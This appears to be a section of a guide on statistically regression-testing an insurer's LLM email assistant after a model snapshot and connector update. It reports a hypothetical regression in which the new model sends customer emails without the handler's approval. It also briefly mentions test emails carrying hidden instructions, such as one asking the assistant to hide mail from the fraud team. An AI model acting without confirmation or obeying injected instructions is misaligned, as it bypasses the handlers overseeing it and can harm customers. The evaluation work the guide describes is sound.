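| | New snapshot passes | New snapshot fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old snapshot passes | 445 | 15 | 460 |
| Old snapshot fails | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 470 | 30 | 500 |

The update fixed 25 cases and broke 15, so 40 of the 500 results changed, a change rate of 8%. Fifteen of the fixes offset the 15 breaks, so three quarters of the changes don't show up in the two-point rise in the pass rate.

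McNemar's test shows whether the rise could be chance. It ignores the 460 cases with the same result on both versions, since they favour neither. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 40 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. With $f$ fixes and $b$ breaks, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(f-b)^2}{f+b} = \frac{(25-15)^2}{40} = 2.5$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.11. Two equally good versions would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine, so the insurer can't conclude that the new snapshot is better overall.

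Comparing the two pass rates as if they came from different sets of cases would waste information, because differences in difficulty between cases would count as noise. Pairing the results case by case makes it possible to detect small changes when the test is large. On about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could attribute a drop of only 0.3 percentage points to compressing the model rather than to chance.

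Their results also show why the change rate shouldn't be treated as a measure of harm. Two compressed versions of the small Llama model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores. The first had no measurable loss of accuracy, while the second lost 0.8 points, a clear decline on a test of that size. The insurer's 8% change rate is therefore a reason to read the changed cases but not to reject the update.

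### What the average hides

The result is much worse on the 40 cases that test whether the model asks before sending an email. The old snapshot passed all 40, but the new one passed 34. In the other six, it sent the email without asking the handler.

All six changes are breaks. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, the chance of six changes in the same direction would be

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

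The factor of 2 is there because six fixes would have been just as surprising. Kübler and colleagues recommend counting only the bad direction when testing whether a model has got worse, which would halve the p-value. The insurer can do that if it decides to before seeing the results.

On the remaining 460 cases, the new snapshot fixed 25 and broke nine, so passes rose from 420 to 436. That gain of 16 outweighs the loss of six in the total. An unapproved email to a customer counts the same as a clumsy greeting in the overall pass rate, and the cases on asking make up only 8% of the set, so a fall from 100% to 85% in that category lowers the overall rate by just 1.2 points.

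The handler who reads the six cases finds the emails well written, so a grader that looked only at the text would have passed them. Abbas and colleagues suggest comparing the action each version takes, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. For the six cases, that comparison shows a change from "ask" to "send". It would miss a reply that leaves out the thirty-day deadline, because the action is the same, so the insurer needs to check both the text and the action.

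Real updates often combine gains and losses in this way. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models the same 2,000 questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 but got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law. The Llama result is firmer, because the number of questions on which Qwen got worse was within the range that randomly swapping the version labels could produce. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, flagged 16 regressions over three updates. Eleven were serious enough to block a release, and some of the 16 occurred in versions that were better overall.

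Knowing in advance which cases an update will break would save time. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, while changes in the probability of its answers helped more on programming and harder mathematics. No sign was reliable on every type of task, and measuring the signs required access to the models' internal probabilities, which many providers withhold. The insurer therefore has to run all of its cases.

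### How much changes without an update

Some of the 40 changed results would have changed without the update. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with identical settings at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the scores changed. When they used different serving software, fewer GPUs or another type of GPU, between 2.4% and 2.8% changed, with no significant loss of accuracy. Assistants that take many steps can vary more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that, in 60,000 runs of coding agents, a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked.

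The insurer therefore runs the old snapshot twice in November. Between those runs, 12 of the 500 results change, six in each direction. The 40 changes seen after the update are well above this noise level, but perhaps a dozen of them have nothing to do with the update. The insurer also compares these runs with the archived answers from March to check that the old snapshot hasn't drifted.

Chishti and colleagues found a possible example of drift when they tested 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the code it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but one function is too little evidence to rule out ordinary variation.

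Repeats also show which individual cases really changed. In Cacioli's study, comparing one temperature-zero answer from each Llama version missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise. About three runs per question were enough for fairly stable results. The insurer does five more runs of its 40 cases on asking. The old snapshot asks every time. With the new one, four of the six broken cases fail in all five runs, and the other two fail in two runs each. The problem is therefore real, and it is slightly wider than the first run suggested, because three cases that passed at first now fail once each.

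### Ten categories and one alarm

The insurer has divided its 500 cases into ten categories, which gives chance ten opportunities to produce an alarming result. If each category had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of categories, which lowers it to 0.5%. The insurer's p-value of 3% would then no longer count as significant. Significance would require at least nine breaks, even with no fixes, so the assistant could stop asking in eight of the 40 cases without the test flagging the change.

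Kübler and colleagues offer a less wasteful method called the max drop test. It estimates how often the worst category would look this bad if every changed result were a coin toss. Suppose the other 34 changes are spread over the other nine categories, three or four in each. Four breaks out of four would be less extreme than six out of six, so only the category on asking could produce a result this extreme. The chance is one in 64, or about 1.6%, counting only the bad direction.

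The insurer has an even simpler answer. It named this category in March as one that could block a release, so it isn't picking the worst of ten results after the fact. If the score had fallen in a category without that status, the sensible next step would be to write new cases for it and test again.

The production contract requires 40 passes out of 40, so it also blocks the release without any calculation. The statistics help the insurer decide whether the update caused the failures, but even one email sent without permission is reason enough to investigate.

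### Failures too rare for 40 cases

In the broken cases, the handler had written something like "please sort this out with the customer", which the new snapshot treats as permission to send the email. The insurer adds a sentence to the system prompt saying that only an explicit yes to the finished email counts as permission, and all 40 cases pass again.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the insurer wrote the sentence with those very cases in mind. Even 40 passes on fresh cases would leave room for a failure rate of up to about 7%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 200 requests, the insurer needs about 600 independent trials:

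$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{600} \approx 0.95$$

The trials have to be different requests from different situations, because 600 runs of one email would only show how reliably the assistant handles that email. The insurer writes 600 varied requests, runs them on the corrected system and finds no unapproved emails. The insurer can then be about 95% confident that the failure rate for requests like these is below one in 200.

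With 10,000 requests a month, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 50 unapproved emails. Establishing a much lower limit by testing isn't practical. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that demonstrating very small failure rates takes many trials, and a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. The insurer therefore changes its own software to hold every outgoing email until the handler presses a button. The model's behavior then matters less, though a handler can still press the button without reading the email.

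### When the grader has changed

A program can check whether the assistant asked before sending, because the log records the order of events. The insurer uses another language model to grade the quality of the replies, and that model can change too.

Suppose the insurer replaces its grader between March and November. The old grader passed 460 of the old snapshot's answers, but the new one is more lenient and passes 472 of the same answers. If the new snapshot's 470 passes came from the new grader, the apparent gain of ten is really a loss of two. The insurer avoids this mistake by having one grader mark both sets of answers, in mixed order and without the version names.

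Assuming that newer models are stricter won't correct for a new grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, and the newer Gemma model was perhaps slightly stricter. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. Its average score would have hidden this and made it look only lenient.

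Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it. If the grader gives nearly every example the same score, the organisation shouldn't use it. If the ranking of the examples has changed, the organisation should rescore everything or keep the old grader. If the scores have only moved up or down together, it can adjust them. When the grader changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test showed that the new grader was stricter and that its scores should be adjusted. On a larger set of proposals, the adjustment reduced the graders' disagreement about which proposals passed the cut-off from 33% to 19%, so the two were still not interchangeable.

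Human grades make it possible to tell a worse assistant from a harsher grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current grader regularly mark a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The assistant can't affect those answers, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs.

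A grader can also become less accurate while its model stays the same, because the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift. If the insurer starts selling pet insurance in October, a grader whose instructions cover only houses may misjudge the new replies. The 100 human-graded answers from March wouldn't reveal this, so people also have to grade some recent ones.

### Testing what the connector can do

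So far the insurer has tested only the model. The assistant could not delete an email or create an inbox rule in any of the 500 cases, because the old connector had no tools for either. If a customer's message asked the assistant to hide all future mail from the insurer's fraud team, it could only reply that it was unable to. The insurer would record a pass without learning what the same model would do if it had a tool for creating rules.

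The connector test begins with a comparison that needs no model at all:

| | March | November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `send_mail` | The same three, plus `delete_mail` and `create_rule` |
| Inputs of `send_mail` | Recipient, subject, text | The same, plus an optional hidden recipient |
| Scopes | `Mail.Read`, `Mail.Send` | The same, plus `Mail.ReadWrite` and `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` |
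| Approval | Required for `send_mail` | Required for `send_mail`; none set for the new tools |

Hashes of the definitions quickly show that `send_mail` has changed, but someone has to read the new definition to notice the hidden recipient. The insurer uses the same account for both lists, because a server may show more tools to an account with more scopes. The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers return their tools in a fixed order, which makes the lists easier to compare. If the server doesn't send change notices, the insurer has to fetch the list on a schedule, for example every morning.

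The insurer keeps both new tools off in the live system and tries them with a test mailbox that can send email only to the insurer's own addresses. A test account alone may not isolate the test enough, because an administrator's consent can cover the whole organisation, as it does for Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector. The insurer should use a separate test tenant or restrict the connector to the test user before it accepts any new scopes.

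The test then has four steps:

1. With the new tools off, staff ask the assistant to create a rule and check that no rule appears in the mailbox.
2. With the tools on but the new scopes missing, they check that the email service refuses.
3. With everything on, they try requests that need the new tools, requests that don't, and emails with hidden instructions to use them.
4. After each request, they compare the mailbox with its earlier state instead of relying on the assistant's account of what it did.

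The requests in step 3 test a power that didn't exist in March, so the insurer can't check whether the results are "no worse than before". It has to decide how many wrong deletions it would accept, which may well be none.

Because both updates arrived in the same week, the insurer also tests them together. It can recreate the old connector with a small stand-in server that returns the tool list from March and prepared replies. These are the passes on the original 40 cases, before the insurer corrected the prompt:

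| | Old connector tools | New connector tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old snapshot | 40 | 40 |
| New snapshot | 34 | 28 |

The new tools cause no extra failures with the old snapshot, but they cause six with the new one. Perhaps the longer list of actions makes the new model more likely to act. Testing the two updates separately, the new snapshot with the old tools and the updated connector with the old snapshot, would have missed these six failures. The insurer decides to release the new snapshot with the corrected prompt and leave the two new tools turned off.

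### Releasing in stages and going back

For the first week, the new version processes copies of real email and can't send anything. Then 5% of handlers use it for two weeks, half of all handlers use it for another two, and finally everyone does. Each handler stays on one version so a strange reply is easy to trace.

The small stage is for catching frequent problems. At 10,000 requests a month, 5% of the handlers produce about 250 requests in two weeks, so a failure that occurs once in 200 requests has a 71% chance of appearing at least once. The next stage produces 2,500 requests and would almost certainly include several such failures. Someone still has to notice them, so the insurer reads a random sample of replies as well as the complaints.

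It also decides beforehand when to check the figures and what would make it stop. Checking an ordinary significance test after every new result often raises false alarms. When Li tested a grader's scores this way, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed. Sequential tests avoid this problem because their thresholds account for repeated checks.

To go back, the insurer needs both the old model identifier and the old prompt, since the new sentence in the prompt was written for the new snapshot and hasn't been through the March tests. Reversing a connector update is harder, because the vendor runs the server and the old version no longer exists, but the insurer can turn tools off or revoke scopes. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* states that revoking a scope for Claude's connector takes effect immediately for everyone in the organisation.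 These steps don't recall emails the assistant has already sent or remove inbox rules it has already created, so the insurer needs a log to find them.

Some organisations might prefer to keep both models and send only risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests. Of the three examples they describe in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, losing some of the new model's correct answers roughly cancelled out the benefit of avoiding its mistakes.

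Both plans end when the provider retires the old snapshot. The insurer spends ten days testing and five weeks on the first three stages, so the old snapshot remains available for only 15 days after everyone has switched. If a problem appears in the third week after the switch, the insurer can no longer return to the old snapshot. It therefore prepares a mode in which the assistant only drafts replies, and it tests a second model as a possible replacement. Before the deadline, it also runs the old snapshot several more times on all its cases and stores the answers for later comparisons.

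*Version Drift* recommends giving every published evaluation a status. The March report is current while the old snapshot is in use. During the retest, the insurer may treat it as provisional for the new snapshot. After the switch, it is a historical record, useful for comparison but no longer a reason to trust the assistant.

### What a useful change notice contains

The insurer discovered the hidden recipient and the eagerness to send by itself. A better notice could have pointed it to both. Chishti and colleagues observe that providers' release notes describe general improvements but rarely disclose regressions or come in a form that a program can read. A useful notice for the insurer's two updates would contain the following:

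| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What changed | The exact old and new model identifiers; the connector's old and new version numbers |
| When and where | Date and time for each platform and region |
| Which parts | New weights and safety filter; serving software unchanged |
| Known regressions, with numbers | "Acts without confirmation in 3% of 2,000 test tasks; previously 0.5%" |
| New powers | `delete_mail` and `create_rule`, with their scopes and whether they start on or off |
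| Changed definitions | `send_mail` accepts a hidden recipient |
| What the customer must do | Review the new scopes; do nothing to keep the new tools off |
| Way back | The old snapshot works until a stated date; the old connector is no longer available |

The notice gives both rates because, as with GPT-6.2's hidden failures, a ratio alone wouldn't show the size of the problem. From the example's 3% rate, the insurer could calculate a 95% chance that 100 varied requests would include at least one such failure.

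Even a complete notice only helps the insurer decide where to look first. The insurer should then send its own notice to its claims handlers, which can be much shorter. It should tell them that the assistant changed on Monday, that it may be quicker to suggest sending, and that they should read the recipient line before they send anything.
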